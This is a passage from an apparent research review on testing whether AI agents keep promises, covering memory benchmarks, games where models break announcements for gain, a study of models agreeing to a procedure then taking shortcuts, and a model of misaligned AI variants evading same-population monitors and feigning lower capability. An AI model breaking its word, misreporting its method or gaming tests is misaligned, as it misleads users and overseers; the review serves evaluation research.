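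| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |

The combination did best for every model, but only Luna's gain over the policy alone clearly exceeds the statistical uncertainty. So a formal record of a commitment needs a current status as well as a creditor, and the assistant needs a rule about who may change that status.

### Acting at the right moment

An assistant that hasn't been released from a promise has to remember it at the right time. Psychologists call this prospective memory and distinguish it from recalling a fact when asked.

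*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test called Virtual Week for AI agents. Across 80 steps in a simulated week, the agent chooses everyday activities while deciding whether any of 81 postponed tasks is due. A task might be to take medication at 21:00 or to book an appointment when a slot opens. Some cues appear only if the agent checks a clock, an inbox or another source of information.

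Missed tasks and actions that were not due both lower the score. It is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct actions, FP the number of actions that were not due, and FN the number of missed tasks. An agent that does seven of ten due tasks and three that aren't due scores 14/20, or 70%.

Liu and Gabriel tried eight models in eight setups. The best setup, which let the agent choose whether to receive regular nudges to check for cues, averaged 65.1% across the models and reached 79.1% with GPT-5.4. In every setup, the models on average completed no more than half of the tasks carried over from an earlier day, and no more than half of those whose instructions had changed. Automatic nudges every 30 minutes helped most with the changed tasks, but false alarms across the eight models rose from 199 with the basic agent to 489.

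Better records help here too. In *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, Zhao and Wu (2026) stored each intention with its trigger, action and status (pending, done or cancelled). DeepSeek-Chat's score rose from 67.7% to 82.9%, and its misses on changed tasks fell from 55.6% to 22.2%. The week has only nine changed tasks, so the number of misses fell from five to two.

In *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated whether an intention is still pending from whether now is the time to act. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76% with their system and 52% with no added memory. In one of their examples, the agent has to call an insurance desk at a set time, and the user later cancels the call. An agent with a conventional memory system retrieved the related notes but proposed the call too early, then proposed it again after the cancellation.

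*TriggerBench*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), tests whether an agent speaks up without being asked. For example, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things, and then says they have arrived, at which point the agent should remind them about the cello. The 1,265 tasks also cover deadlines, personal rules, interrupted work and unsafe shortcuts in code. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly about the earlier fact, it answered at least 98% of questions correctly, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens (a token is a short word or part of one). But as conversations grew to that length, the rate at which it acted on the fact unprompted fell from over 90% to under 40%.

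A model can also remind people too readily. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, gave 98% of the reminders that were due in the simpler tasks, but when the user had already dealt with the problem, it stayed silent only 44% of the time.

Most of these users never asked for a reminder, so a missed one is not a broken commitment. On tasks like the cello one, GPT-4.1's success rose from 57% to 100% when the user had explicitly asked for a reminder. Neither PM-Bench nor TriggerBench tests whether a promise from the model would have any effect beyond that of the request.

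None of these studies covers the newest models, so current rates may be better. As Tang and colleagues point out, they also assume that the agent is still running when it is time to act. Remembering when to act isn't always enough, either. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that an action someone authorized last week may no longer be permitted today, and that existing benchmarks rarely check for this.

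### Why forgetting needs its own score

Felix sees the same result, a missing report, whether the assistant forgot it, obeyed a colleague who had no right to cancel it, or remembered the promise and chose to break it. Better notes might fix the first problem and a clear policy the second, but neither would stop an assistant that breaks promises for gain.

The standing experiment shows how easily a tester could confuse forgetting a promise with accepting a release from it. Llama dropped its promise in 64% of runs when nobody had tried to cancel it, and in 61% when someone without standing had tried. Without the first figure, the researchers would have mistaken Llama's forgetting for obedience to the wrong person.

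Even the comparison can mislead, because all the promises Sol dropped when nobody had cancelled came from one type of task, in which the creditor asked for an announcement but never supplied the text. Sol asked for the text, and the scripted creditor only confirmed that the announcement was still wanted. The researchers acknowledge that this was a defect in the task, not the model.

As a further check, TriggerBench suggests asking the assistant afterwards what it had promised. If it can't say, the likely problem is memory. If it can, it may have missed the moment to act or decided not to, and the tester has to look further.

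Forgetting a promise is not excused just because it differs from disloyalty. Hinchman counts it as a betrayal of trust, although it needn't show a lack of concern for the other person. Katherine Hawley also requires diligence, and an assistant that could have saved a note but didn't has been careless. If the operator's storage lost the note, the complaint is better directed at the operator.

### Notice, excuses and repair

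People plan around promises, so it matters when they learn that one won't be kept. If Felix hears on Thursday that the report won't come, he can compile the figures himself or move the meeting, but if he finds out on Friday afternoon, he can do neither.

Models often fail to notify the creditor unless someone instructs them to. In some episodes of the standing experiment, a colleague correctly said the promised action was impossible. The right response was to check the claim, drop the promise and tell the creditor why. No model did all three in more than 22% of runs, with or without the policy. When a colleague named by the creditor cancelled the request, the models told the creditor in at most 19% of runs without the policy. With the policy, the rate ranged from 16% for Qwen3.5-9B to 88% for Sol. The true figures are probably lower, because the language model that judged these messages was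 more lenient than the human annotator.

An excuse also has to be true. An assistant might tell Felix that the sales data was corrupted when it had never opened the file. A tester who gave credit for any explanation would reward this false excuse, so testers need to check explanations against the log.

After a failure, what the assistant still owes depends on why the promise mattered. Riedener and Schwind describe a father who promised his children to give up tobacco and then smoked at a party. He owes them an apology, and he also has to stay off cigarettes from then on, because his health still matters to them. In another case, Norah has promised to return Oscar's book by Saturday, but Helen takes it on a trip and brings it back to Norah on Sunday. Norah must then give it to Oscar. If Helen had taken the book straight to Oscar, Norah would have had nothing left to do.

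By the same reasoning, Felix's assistant should send the report on Saturday if he can still use it. If he needed the figures only for Friday's meeting, a late copy does little to make up for the missed deadline, and the assistant would do better to ask him what would help now.

Apologies are weak evidence of repair. *From Apology to Action* (2026) studied AI agents that could apologize and offer compensation while playing strategic games. Across the models, agents that used cooperative language or offered compensation did not consistently go on to cooperate. An evaluator should therefore look at what the assistant does after it apologizes.

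Evaluations should score notice and repair separately from the original failure, so that they don't cancel it out. Otherwise an assistant could promise every report by Friday, miss half the deadlines, and still earn full marks by explaining each failure promptly and courteously.

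## Keeping a promise when breaking it pays

So far, Felix's assistant has had nothing to gain by breaking its promises. It has forgotten reports and lost data, but sending a report never conflicted with another goal. A promise's effect on behavior is easiest to see when keeping it does conflict with another goal. Suppose the assistant has been told to finish Felix's report as early as possible, and it has promised another department's assistant to leave a shared server free on Thursday night. If it has nothing to run that night, it will leave the server free even without the promise, just as Kant would have taken his walk anyway. If using the server would finish the report a day sooner and the assistant still stays off it, the promise may be the reason.

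The merchant Trifonov repaid the officer only for as long as repaying was profitable, whereas an honest borrower would repay even when tempted to keep the money. Researchers often study this kind of temptation with games, because the rules fix exactly what a player gains from each choice.

### Cheap talk and a shared bill

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and doesn't bind the sender. Cheap talk can still be useful. For example, friends who want to meet at a café have good reason to tell each other the truth about where they are going. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people playing repeated games with AI partners, lists three ways talk can support cooperation. It can help players coordinate and let them renegotiate after a breakdown, neither of which requires anyone to feel bound, and it can let them make promises that they feel committed to.

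A nonbinding promise is harder to believe when the speaker gains by breaking it. In a game called the Diner's Dilemma, five people agree to split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish is worth $10 to whoever eats it and adds $8 to the bill, while the cheap dish is worth $5 and adds $2. Each diner's payoff is the worth of their dish minus a fifth of the bill.

| What the five order | Payoff with the cheap dish | Payoff with the expensive dish |
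|---|---|---|
| All cheap | $3.00 | – |
| Four cheap, one expensive | $1.80 | $6.80 |
| One cheap, four expensive | −$1.80 | $3.20 |
| All expensive | – | $2.00 |

Switching from the cheap meal to the expensive one gives a diner $5 more enjoyment and adds $6 to the bill, of which she pays only $1.20. She gains $3.80 whatever the others order, and they lose $1.20 each. If everyone switches, each diner ends up with $2 instead of $3.

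Before ordering, each diner announces what she will have. Keeping her word means giving up $3.80 if she said "cheap" and nothing if she said "expensive."

### Six games and nine models

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on this game and five others. In the other games, players decide whether to volunteer for a burdensome task, whether to go to a bar that is fun only when fewer than half of them go, how many fish to take from a shared lake, how much to pay into a common pool, and how hard to work on a project whose reward depends on whoever works least. The model read the rules, what it had "publicly announced", and the other players' announcements, then chose an action. The researchers covered every combination of announcements for groups of three, four and five, asked each question five times, and recorded the most common answer.

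On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate was 29.4% for Qwen3-30B, 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, and between 54% and 67% for the other seven. Shi and colleagues sorted the departures into four kinds and measured how often models made each kind when they had the opportunity.

| Kind of departure | Effect on the player | Effect on the group | Rate when available |
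|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not gain | Better off | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not gain | No better off | 19.3% |

Many win-win departures would be odd to complain about. In one scenario, three players share a lake that collapses if they take more than nine fish in total. The model has announced that it will take two fish, and the others have announced four each. If everyone does as announced, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything, but if the model takes only one, the lake survives and everybody gains. The study counts this as a lie, though the other two players would surely have released the model from its announcement if it had asked.

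Other win-win departures can do harm, because they are win-win only if everyone else keeps their word. If two players have both said they will volunteer, either can drop out and gain a dollar while the other does the job. If both drop out and nobody else steps in, they lose $5 each.

The selfish departures are closest to breaking a promise for gain in the ordinary sense. In the Diner's Dilemma, five of the nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, ordered the expensive dish every time they had announced the cheap one. Llama-3.3-70B seldom did this, but it ordered the cheap dish every time it had announced the expensive one. That also counts towards its rate of broken announcements, although it makes the shared bill smaller. On John Searle's account, a promise has to be of something the hearer wants, so "I'll have the expensive dish" is not a promise to the rest of the table. The 56.6%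 figure therefore includes both broken promises and changes of plan that wronged nobody.

### Did the announcements make any difference?

The study had no condition without an announcement, so it can't show directly whether making one changed how models acted. But it allows an indirect check, because the researchers paired each possible announcement by the model with each situation equally often. A player that ignored its own announcement would contradict it half the time in the three games with two options and five times in six in the three games with six options, an average of 66.7% across the six games.

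GPT-5-mini's average was exactly 66.7%, and it was at or very close to the expected rate in every game, so its announcements seem to have made no difference to what it did. The overall average of 56.6% is lower than complete indifference would produce, so most of the models seem to have given their announcements some weight. Qwen3-30B never departed from its announcement in the common-pool game, but it may have been either respecting a commitment or repeating a number from its prompt. In the bar game with three or four players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it had announced in every scenario, which neither honesty nor indifference explains.

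The instructions make it harder to interpret the departures as untrustworthiness. They included the line "You must make a strategic decision to maximize your outcome", and the rules repeated the goal of maximizing payout. The model was not told that announcements should count. Each game was also a single encounter, so the model had no reputation to protect and faced no retaliation. Bluffing at poker doesn't show that someone is a liar. Still, companies do instruct agents to get the best price or the earliest delivery, so it is useful to know that such an instruction may be enough to make an agent go back on what it announced.

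These promises were also assigned. Shi and colleagues wrote them so that every model would face the same choices and its skill at communicating would not affect the measure of its willingness to deviate. This makes sense for comparing models. They also argued that models that break assigned commitments would probably break their own too, which is much less convincing. If someone forged your signature on a promise, you would have good reason to ignore it, and you might still keep every promise you had made yourself. Assigning the promises also prevents a model from showing restraint by not announcing what it won't do.

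The researchers then had GPT-5.1 grade the reasoning that accompanied 20,428 departures. In 50% of cases, the reasoning never mentioned the announcement. In another 4%, it mentioned the announcement but not the departure, and in 30% it described the change in neutral terms such as "adjusting". The remaining 16% referred to something like lying or breaking a promise, or included strategic reasoning about the announcements. The share that never mentioned the announcement ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini.

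Shi and colleagues concluded that the main problem is unreflective pursuit of the payoff, not deliberate deception. That fits GPT-5-mini well. But the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", and some companies filter the reasoning they release, so silence about a promise is weak evidence that it played no part. The explanations can also contradict the recorded choices. One from Qwen3-30B argued for honouring its commitment to catch no fish, yet the recorded catch was five. (The recorded choice was the most common of five answers, which may be why they don't match.)

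### When the models choose their own words

A follow-up by largely the same team, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), removes two of these problems. Five agents played the same six games for ten rounds and wrote their own announcements. In each round, an agent made a private plan, announced an action, saw the others' announcements, and then acted. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted them. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model.

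| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| Bar | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Fishing | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteering | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Common pool | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Joint project | 15% | 0% | 25% |

Clearly, writing their own announcements didn't make the models keep them. Every model's rate of promise-breaking also depends on the game, so a tester needs to name the game when reporting the rate.

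Claude's perfect record in the joint project is less impressive than it looks, because breaking a promise would have lowered the agent's own payoff. Each player's payoff is three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice the player's own effort. The Claude agents all gave the maximum effort of 5 and earned 5 each. An agent that cut its effort to 4 would have earned only 4.

In the shared-bill game, the GPT-5.2 and Llama agents had similar rates but behaved in opposite ways. The GPT-5.2 agents always ordered the expensive dish and earned $2 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but nearly always ordered the cheap one, and earned almost $3.

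Claude broke all its announcements in the first round of that game, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. It broke fewer because it mostly began to announce that it would order the expensive dish. It went on ordering that dish, so its payoff stayed at about $2. Shi and colleagues describe the same change in groups that mixed Claude with GPT-5.2, where the agents' trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5 while the bill stayed just as high.

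By Katherine Hawley's standard this is an improvement, since the agents left fewer commitments unfulfilled, but they did so by no longer promising anything the others wanted. The common-pool game shows why a tester should also record what agents promise. In that game, Claude's rate of broken announcements fell from 100% to 8% and its average payoff rose from 5 tokens to about 6, so it apparently contributed more and kept its word more often. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 97% to 5%, but its payoff ended at about 5 tokens, which is what players get when nobody contributes.

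In the games where agents broke their word most often, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the agent's private plan. These breaches look more deliberate than the first study suggested. However, the planning prompt had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have implied that the two could differ. The prompt also still included the instruction to maximize the agent's outcome.

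Mixing models could be costly for an agent that relied on the others' announcements. A single Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish when the others said they would, and it averaged $0.02 a round among four Claude agents, who averaged $2.62. But two Llama agents grouped with three GPT-5.2 agents came out ahead.

### Agreeing to a method and taking a shortcut

Models can also break their word when they haven't been told to maximize a payoff. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) studied cases in which an AI system agrees to follow a procedure and then does something quicker. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files. They could read the files one at a time or use a tool that processed them in a batch, so breaking their word would only save them effort.

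In 60 sessions with the default wording, the models agreed to read the files individually at least 90% of the time, but none did so in any session. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed and then took the shortcut in all ten of its sessions.

The default wording may explain much of this result. Shin summarizes it as "check these files", which doesn't ask for any particular method. Using the batch tool doesn't disobey such a request, though a model that volunteers to read each file has still given its word. When the instructions said "do NOT batch read", four of the six models complied 90% to 100% of the time, Llama 3.3 complied 10% of the time, and GPT-4o never complied.

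Other results also suggest that the models' circumstances mattered more than their assurances. Removing the batch tool, and with it the shortcut, raised compliance from 0% to 75%. A single corrective message fixed the problem in all 30 sessions where Shin tried it with the default wording. Compliance also varied widely by task. Models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time when the procedure required it, but masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time. The masking task had no batch tool, so a shortcut tool can't be the whole explanation. Shin's explanation is that training rewards text that looks helpful, and written reasons look more helpful than correctly ordered steps.

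Shin also showed transcripts to nine people who could not see which tools the models had used. By majority vote, they identified none of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the procedure. Random guessing would probably have identified a few, so the raters may have shared a bias towards suspicion. Still, the advice to check the log instead of the model's account seems right and fits the evidence on false reports of finished work.

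The paper's theoretical claims go much further than its data. One theorem is supposed to show that a gap between words and actions is "structurally inevitable" when training rewards only text. But such a reward merely leaves actions unconstrained. To derive a gap, the proof assumes that models will favour shortcuts, which is the point in dispute. Developers also now train agents on the results of their actions, although this could still reward a correct answer reached by the wrong method.

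A second theorem is supposed to show that nobody could detect the gap from text alone. It defines the gap as the part of the behaviour that the text doesn't predict and assumes that this part is independent of the text, so the conclusion follows almost by definition. The theorem doesn't show how much a transcript does reveal.

Shin is the only author, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. The study is good evidence that a model can agree to one thing and do another, but its percentages aren't reliable estimates of how often current agents do this. The two game studies don't cover the latest models either.

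### Contracts, penalties and escrow

Agents may also break agreements that they negotiated themselves. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), AI agents negotiated contracts with each other and then tended to violate them when it was convenient. Forbidding violations in the prompt, or giving the agents the incentives of repeated dealings, made violations less common but often substantially reduced what the agents gained from the contracts. The study concludes that reliable compliance will need real institutional incentives, partly because people may otherwise encourage their agents to cheat for profit.

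*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) addresses a similar problem. People can start and shut down AI agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to lose, and others can treat its promises only as nonbinding talk. The proposed remedy is a contract that all the agents can inspect and sign, written in anything from ordinary English to computer code.

In the shared-bill example, such a contract has to penalize the expensive order itself. Suppose the five diners agree that anyone who orders the expensive dish will pay a $4 fine. Switching to it now gains a diner $3.80 but costs $4, so everybody orders the cheap dish and gets $3. A fine for breaking an announcement would not have this effect, because a diner could announce the expensive dish, order it and pay no fine. Claude did roughly this when there was no fine.

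Escrow works in a similar way. A third party holds the money until someone has verified the work. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests keeping an agent's reward in escrow and having agents deposit computing resources that they forfeit if they violate a contract. It also suggests publishing agents' audit histories, so that agents with bad records lose future work. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses arrangements like those on the fundraising site Kickstarter, where a pledge takes effect only if enough other people pledge too. Such arrangements help when each party would cooperate if it could be sure that the others would.

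All of this can make an agent more dependable, but it makes a test of commitment-keeping harder to interpret. With the $4 fine in place, an agent that gives weight to its promise will order the cheap dish, and so will one that only counts dollars. A perfect score would show that the fine works, but not what either agent would do if the fine fell to $3 or nobody checked the orders. If the restaurant caught only half of the offenders, the fine would have to exceed $7.60 to deter the agent that only counts dollars.

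An evaluator could therefore use Karen Jones's test and remove the prospect of punishment. Running an agent with the penalties it will face in use shows how far users can rely on the agent and the penalties together. Running it without the penalties, but with the temptation to break its promise still in place, can show whether the promise itself affects what the agent does. Tests of reputation don't show this by themselves. *CoopEval* (2026), for example, studies whether mechanisms such as showing players one another's records sustain cooperation, but Shi and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure whether agents do what they said they would.

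Many users would be content with enforcement. If Felix's supplier gets paid only on delivery, Felix may not care why the goods arrive. AI systems may also tend to choose enforcement. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which language models hired others to do work. The models chose enforceable contracts where people often promised a bonus and relied on trust, and models with stronger reasoning favored these contracts even more.

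Enforcement also has drawbacks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments also enables extortion and brinkmanship, since a threat is more frightening if the agent can't back down. Binding an agent too tightly can also prevent people from correcting a mistake. For example, an escrow program that pays on delivery will pay for furniture Felix has cancelled, unless its rules let him release the supplier from the order.

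### Deals between people and AI systems

The stakes would be higher if developers made deals with AI systems whose goals they could not verify. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses mathematical models to study when cooperation between humans and AI would last. Halting an AI system can leave both sides worse off. A credible promise would avoid that loss, but such a promise is hard to make.

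In one of the models, AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share *x* of its resources to humans, and a misaligned one leaves nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and confiscate a share *σ* of its resources. The misaligned variant loses an average share of *σq*, so it spreads whenever *σq* is less than *x*. If aligned variants give up 20% of their resources and monitors catch half of the misaligned ones, the monitors must confiscate more than 40% of each caught variant's resources to stop misaligned variants from spreading.

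Enforcement becomes fragile if the monitors are AI systems from the same population. The paper assumes that the chance of detection then falls in proportion to the share of misaligned variants. Suppose the monitors would catch half of the offenders if every monitor were aligned, and that each offender caught loses 80% of its resources. Misaligned variants then die out if they start as less than half of the population, but take over if they start as more than half. A developer could therefore see a long record of compliance that depended on the initial share of misaligned variants, which it wasn't tracking.

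A promise that an AI system would keep without being monitored would be very valuable here, but hard to get evidence for. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that AI negotiators could make commitments to one another based on their values, and lists how to stop agents from falsely claiming such commitments as an open problem. The mutualism paper adds that, under some assumptions, a capable AI system does better by appearing less capable than it is. A system that can gain by performing badly on a test of ability could also gain by performing well on a test of promise-keeping, if passing gets it a better deal. Passing would then not show that the system keeps its promises when breaking them benefits it.

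## Whether commitment-keeping is more than reliability, and how to test for it

Experiments on AI promises usually end in a percentage, such as how often a model ordered the dish it had announced or dropped a promise that nobody had cancelled. Someone who cares only about reliability could say that these percentages are reliability scores, and that evaluators don't need a second target. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

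1. Every test of promise-keeping yields a rate at which a system does something under set conditions.
2. Such a rate is a reliability.
3. So commitment-keeping is reliability at one more task.

### Where the argument fails

The first premise doesn't account for questions about promises that take two rates to answer. If 80% of the patients who take a drug recover, doctors still don't know whether the drug works, because 80% might have recovered without it. Similarly, the share of promises that Felix's assistant keeps doesn't show whether promising changes what it does. To find out, a tester has to subtract from that share the rate at which the assistant does the same things without having promised to.

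The result is a difference between two rates, not a success rate at any task. A defender of the argument could try to make it one by counting a pair of runs as a success if the assistant sends the report it promised and doesn't send the one it never promised, but nobody requires an assistant to withhold reports. Marta is glad to get hers, and each extra report she gets makes her assistant more reliable while shrinking the difference.

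The second premise is true only if someone has settled what the system is required to do. In most benchmarks, the tester settles this before the run. With a promise, the system sets the requirement by what it says, and the person it made the promise to can cancel it, as Felix did when his meeting was called off.

The defender can reasonably reply that a tester can write one general requirement in advance: a system must do what it has told someone it will do, unless a person with standing releases it. The rate at which a system meets this requirement is a kind of reliability, and it's worth measuring. It is an unusual kind, though, because the system's own promises determine what it is tested on, so an assistant can raise its score by no longer promising difficult reports.

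Even with both premises repaired, the conclusion leaves out why an agent acts, which matters to commitment-keeping but not to reliability. A tester can't observe an agent's reasons directly, but they affect how it behaves when conditions change. If Kant goes out every dry day, but on wet days only when he has given someone his word, then his behavior on wet days shows that his word matters to him. His behavior on dry days can't show this, because he would have gone out anyway.

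Much of the argument still holds. The evidence for commitment-keeping is how often systems do things, so testers don't need a new kind of instrument to collect it. A user who will face the same conditions as the test and wants only the result needs only the success rate. But a quantity that testers calculate from reliabilities need not be a reliability itself. Surveyors, for example, calculate a hill's steepness from several heights and can't determine it from any one of them.

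### Experiments that isolate a promise

Economists have had the same difficulty with people, since someone who promises to be generous might have been generous anyway. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) studied pairs of players in California, in a game with the same payoffs as the later experiment on promises from robots. Player A could end the game with $5 each or let player B decide. B could then take $14, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A a five-in-six chance of $12.

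Without messages, 44% of the Bs chose to roll, compared with 67% when B could first write to A. In a second version, which paid both players $7 if A ended the game, letting B write first raised the share who rolled from 25% to 49%. Messages from A to B had no such effect.

Across both versions, Bs who promised to roll did so 79% of the time, compared with 33% for those who could have promised but didn't. This gap may overstate the effect of promising, because Bs chose whether to promise, and generous people may promise more readily. But the researchers decided which Bs could write. Across both versions, being able to write raised the share of Bs who rolled from 34% to 57%, and 53% of those who could write made a promise. If being able to write had no effect on those who didn't promise, promising raised the rate among those who did by about 23/0.53, or 43 percentage points.

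Charness and Dufwenberg explained this as guilt about disappointing people. Let *τ* be B's estimate of the probability that A assigns to B rolling. A roll is worth $10 to A on average, so B believes that A expects 10*τ* dollars. If B takes the $14, B feels guilt worth 10*γτ* dollars, where *γ* is B's sensitivity to guilt. Taking the money earns B $4 more than rolling, so B rolls if 10*γτ* is greater than 4. For example, a player with a sensitivity of 0.6 takes the money when *τ* is 0.5, because the guilt is worth $3. If a promise raises *τ* to 0.8, the guilt is worth $4.80 and the same player rolls.

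On this account, a promise works only by raising expectations. If a third person convinced A that B would roll, and B knew it, that should work just as well as a promise from B.

Vanberg tested this in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). In Jena, Germany, 192 students exchanged messages in pairs, and most promised to roll if chance gave them the decision. Chance then picked a decider in each pair, and Vanberg gave half of the deciders a new partner who had been writing to someone else. The deciders knew about the switch and could read what their new partner had been promised, but the partners didn't know whether a switch had happened. The table shows what deciders did after promising to roll.

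| The decider's partner | Share who rolled |
|---|---|
| The person who received the decider's promise | 73% |
| Someone who had received another player's promise | 54% |
| Someone who had received no promise | 52% |

The partners in the first two rows had the same grounds for expecting a roll, and the deciders' guesses about those expectations did not differ significantly. Yet deciders were 19 percentage points more likely to roll when they had made the promise themselves. If guilt about disappointing someone were the whole explanation, the two rates should have been about equal. Another player's promise made almost no difference to whether deciders rolled.

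Later experiments in Rome complicate this result. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, varied the chance of a switch. When the chance was 75%, deciders kept 58% of their own promises, but deciders who had promised someone else carried out only 28% of the promises other players had made. When the chance was 25%, the figures were 51% and 47%, too close to count as a difference.

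*Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2021) then used the switch in the original game, where only B could write. Among the Bs who had made a promise, 74% kept it and 70% carried out someone else's, again no significant difference, but only 59% rolled for a partner who had received no promise. In this game, expectations seem to have mattered more than who had made the promise. The researchers suggest that Vanberg's students, who could write back and forth, were honouring something like an agreement, which may motivate people differently from a one-sided promise.

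The same data suggest that people who make promises differ from those who don't. Among switched players whose new partner had received no promise from anyone, 59% of those who had made a promise to somebody else rolled, compared with 39% of those who had made none. Neither group owed this partner a roll, so the gap probably comes from differences between the players. An AI system that chooses when to promise could produce a similar gap by promising mainly to do tasks it would have done anyway.

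### Switching partners between AI agents

The human results are mixed, but testers can still use the switch. Suppose two purchasing agents work for different companies, and each promises a supplier to keep an order open until Friday. On Wednesday, the tester swaps the two suppliers in half of the runs. The tester tells the agents about the swap and lets each read what its new supplier was promised, but doesn't tell the suppliers. A cheaper offer then arrives. If the agents keep the order open more often for suppliers they made the promise to than for suppliers they inherited, they are responding to something besides the suppliers' expectations.

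If the agents worked for the same company instead of different ones, the promise would arguably be the company's, and the supplier could fairly expect whichever agent took over to keep it, so a gap would be a defect. Testers could therefore run the swap both between companies and within one. An agent that gives weight to its own side's promises should show a gap only when the swap is between companies.

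### The promise effect

The promise effect is how much more often a system does a thing when it has promised it than when it has not, all else equal:

promise effect = P(act, promised) − P(act, not promised)

Suppose systems A and B have both promised to leave a shared server free overnight. Without temptation, each keeps this promise in 94% of cases. The tester then tempts each system with a job that would finish a day sooner if it used the server.

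| | Promised, no temptation | Promised, temptation | Not promised, temptation | Promise effect under temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 94% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| System B | 94% | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

The two systems would score the same on a test without temptation. A test that included temptation, but only cases with a promise, would show that B is more dependable but not why, since B might be less inclined to use other people's servers in general. The column without a promise rules that out, because B uses the server as readily as A does when it hasn't promised not to.

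The promise effect can't replace the success rate. A third system might leave the server free 60% of the time when it had promised to and 30% when it hadn't. Its promise effect would equal B's, but it would break four promises in ten, and anyone who needed the server would do better with B.

The estimate also needs many runs. With 100 independent runs in each of the two conditions under temptation, the 95% confidence interval for B's effect is about 19 to 41 points. With 20 runs in each, it is about 5 to 55 points. The tester learns less from repeating one task than from running many different tasks.

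"All else equal" is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. If a user asks for something only in the promised runs, the request could explain the whole difference, so it should be the same in both sets of runs. A promise also works as a reminder, so the system's reply in the comparison runs could mention the action without promising to do it, as in "the server is usually quiet on Thursdays". The conversations should be equally long too. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* does this by putting small talk and unrelated minor requests wherever an episode doesn't need a message.

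Assigning promises to the system avoids the selection problem in the human data, but the system may not treat the words as its own. If it writes its own promises, the selection problem returns. As a compromise based on Charness and Dufwenberg's design, the tester could decide at random whether the system gets a chance to reply before the work begins, and divide the overall change in its behaviour by the share of runs in which it made a promise. As with the human players, this assumes that a chance to reply makes no difference unless the system uses it to promise. The tester would need to check this assumption separately, because writing a reply might help a model plan.

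The repeated games that Shi and colleagues ran can't show the promise effect directly, because the agents announced something in every round.

### Systems that always act

An excellent assistant might leave the server free every time, whether or not it had promised to. Its promise effect would be zero, the same as system A's, although it would be much better than system A. A critic could say that the measure penalizes good behaviour.

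A zero here means only that the test had no room to detect an effect. One remedy is to raise the temptation until the system sometimes gives in when it hasn't promised anything. That won't work for a system that never gives in, and some temptations are too dangerous or expensive to stage.

Another remedy is to have the system promise one of several equally good options. Suppose Felix is meeting a client in one of two identical rooms, and his assistant will book it an hour beforehand. Without a promise, the assistant books Room 1 in 80% of runs, perhaps because it comes first in the list. In some runs it promises Felix Room 1 and in others Room 2, and he tells the client where to go. If the assistant keeps every promise, promising Room 1 raises that room's share of bookings by 20 points, from 80% to 100%, and promising Room 2 raises its share by 80 points, from 20% to 100%. The average increase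 is 50 points whatever the assistant's habit, because the two shares without a promise always add up to 100%. With *n* equally good options, perfect promise-keeping gives an average increase of 1 − 1/*n*.

Labels can still distort the result. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had language models predict whether people would cooperate in a game. They asked each question with the answer letters in both orders and averaged the scores to cancel out any preference for one letter. A tester could swap the room numbers for the same reason.

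The assistant gives up nothing by keeping a promise of this kind, so the test can't show how it would behave if it were tempted to break one. The assistant might also book Room 2 only because the words "Room 2" are in the conversation. To check, the tester could make Room 1 slightly more convenient at the last minute in every run, and have Felix say in half the runs that he no longer minds which room he gets. The words of the promise remain in the conversation either way. An assistant that responds to the commitment should book Room 2 when the promise stands and Room 1 when Felix has released it from the promise, while one that merely repeats the words will book Room 2 in both cases.

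### What a full test would report

The promise effect covers only one part of commitment-keeping. A full test would report six results separately.

| Part | What the tester does | What the tester reports |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Asks for later actions, some of which the system has no means of doing | Impossible promises made, and reasonable requests declined or hedged |
| Recall | Lets time and other work pass, with no reason to break the promise | How often the system acts when the time comes |
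| Response to release | Has the creditor cancel in some runs and a person without standing in others | Promises carried out after a valid release, and promises dropped after an invalid one |
| Cost tolerance | Raises the gain from breaking the promise in steps | The share of promises kept, and the promise effect, at each step |
| Notice | Makes the promised action impossible before the deadline | How often the creditor hears in time to change plans, and whether the explanation is true |
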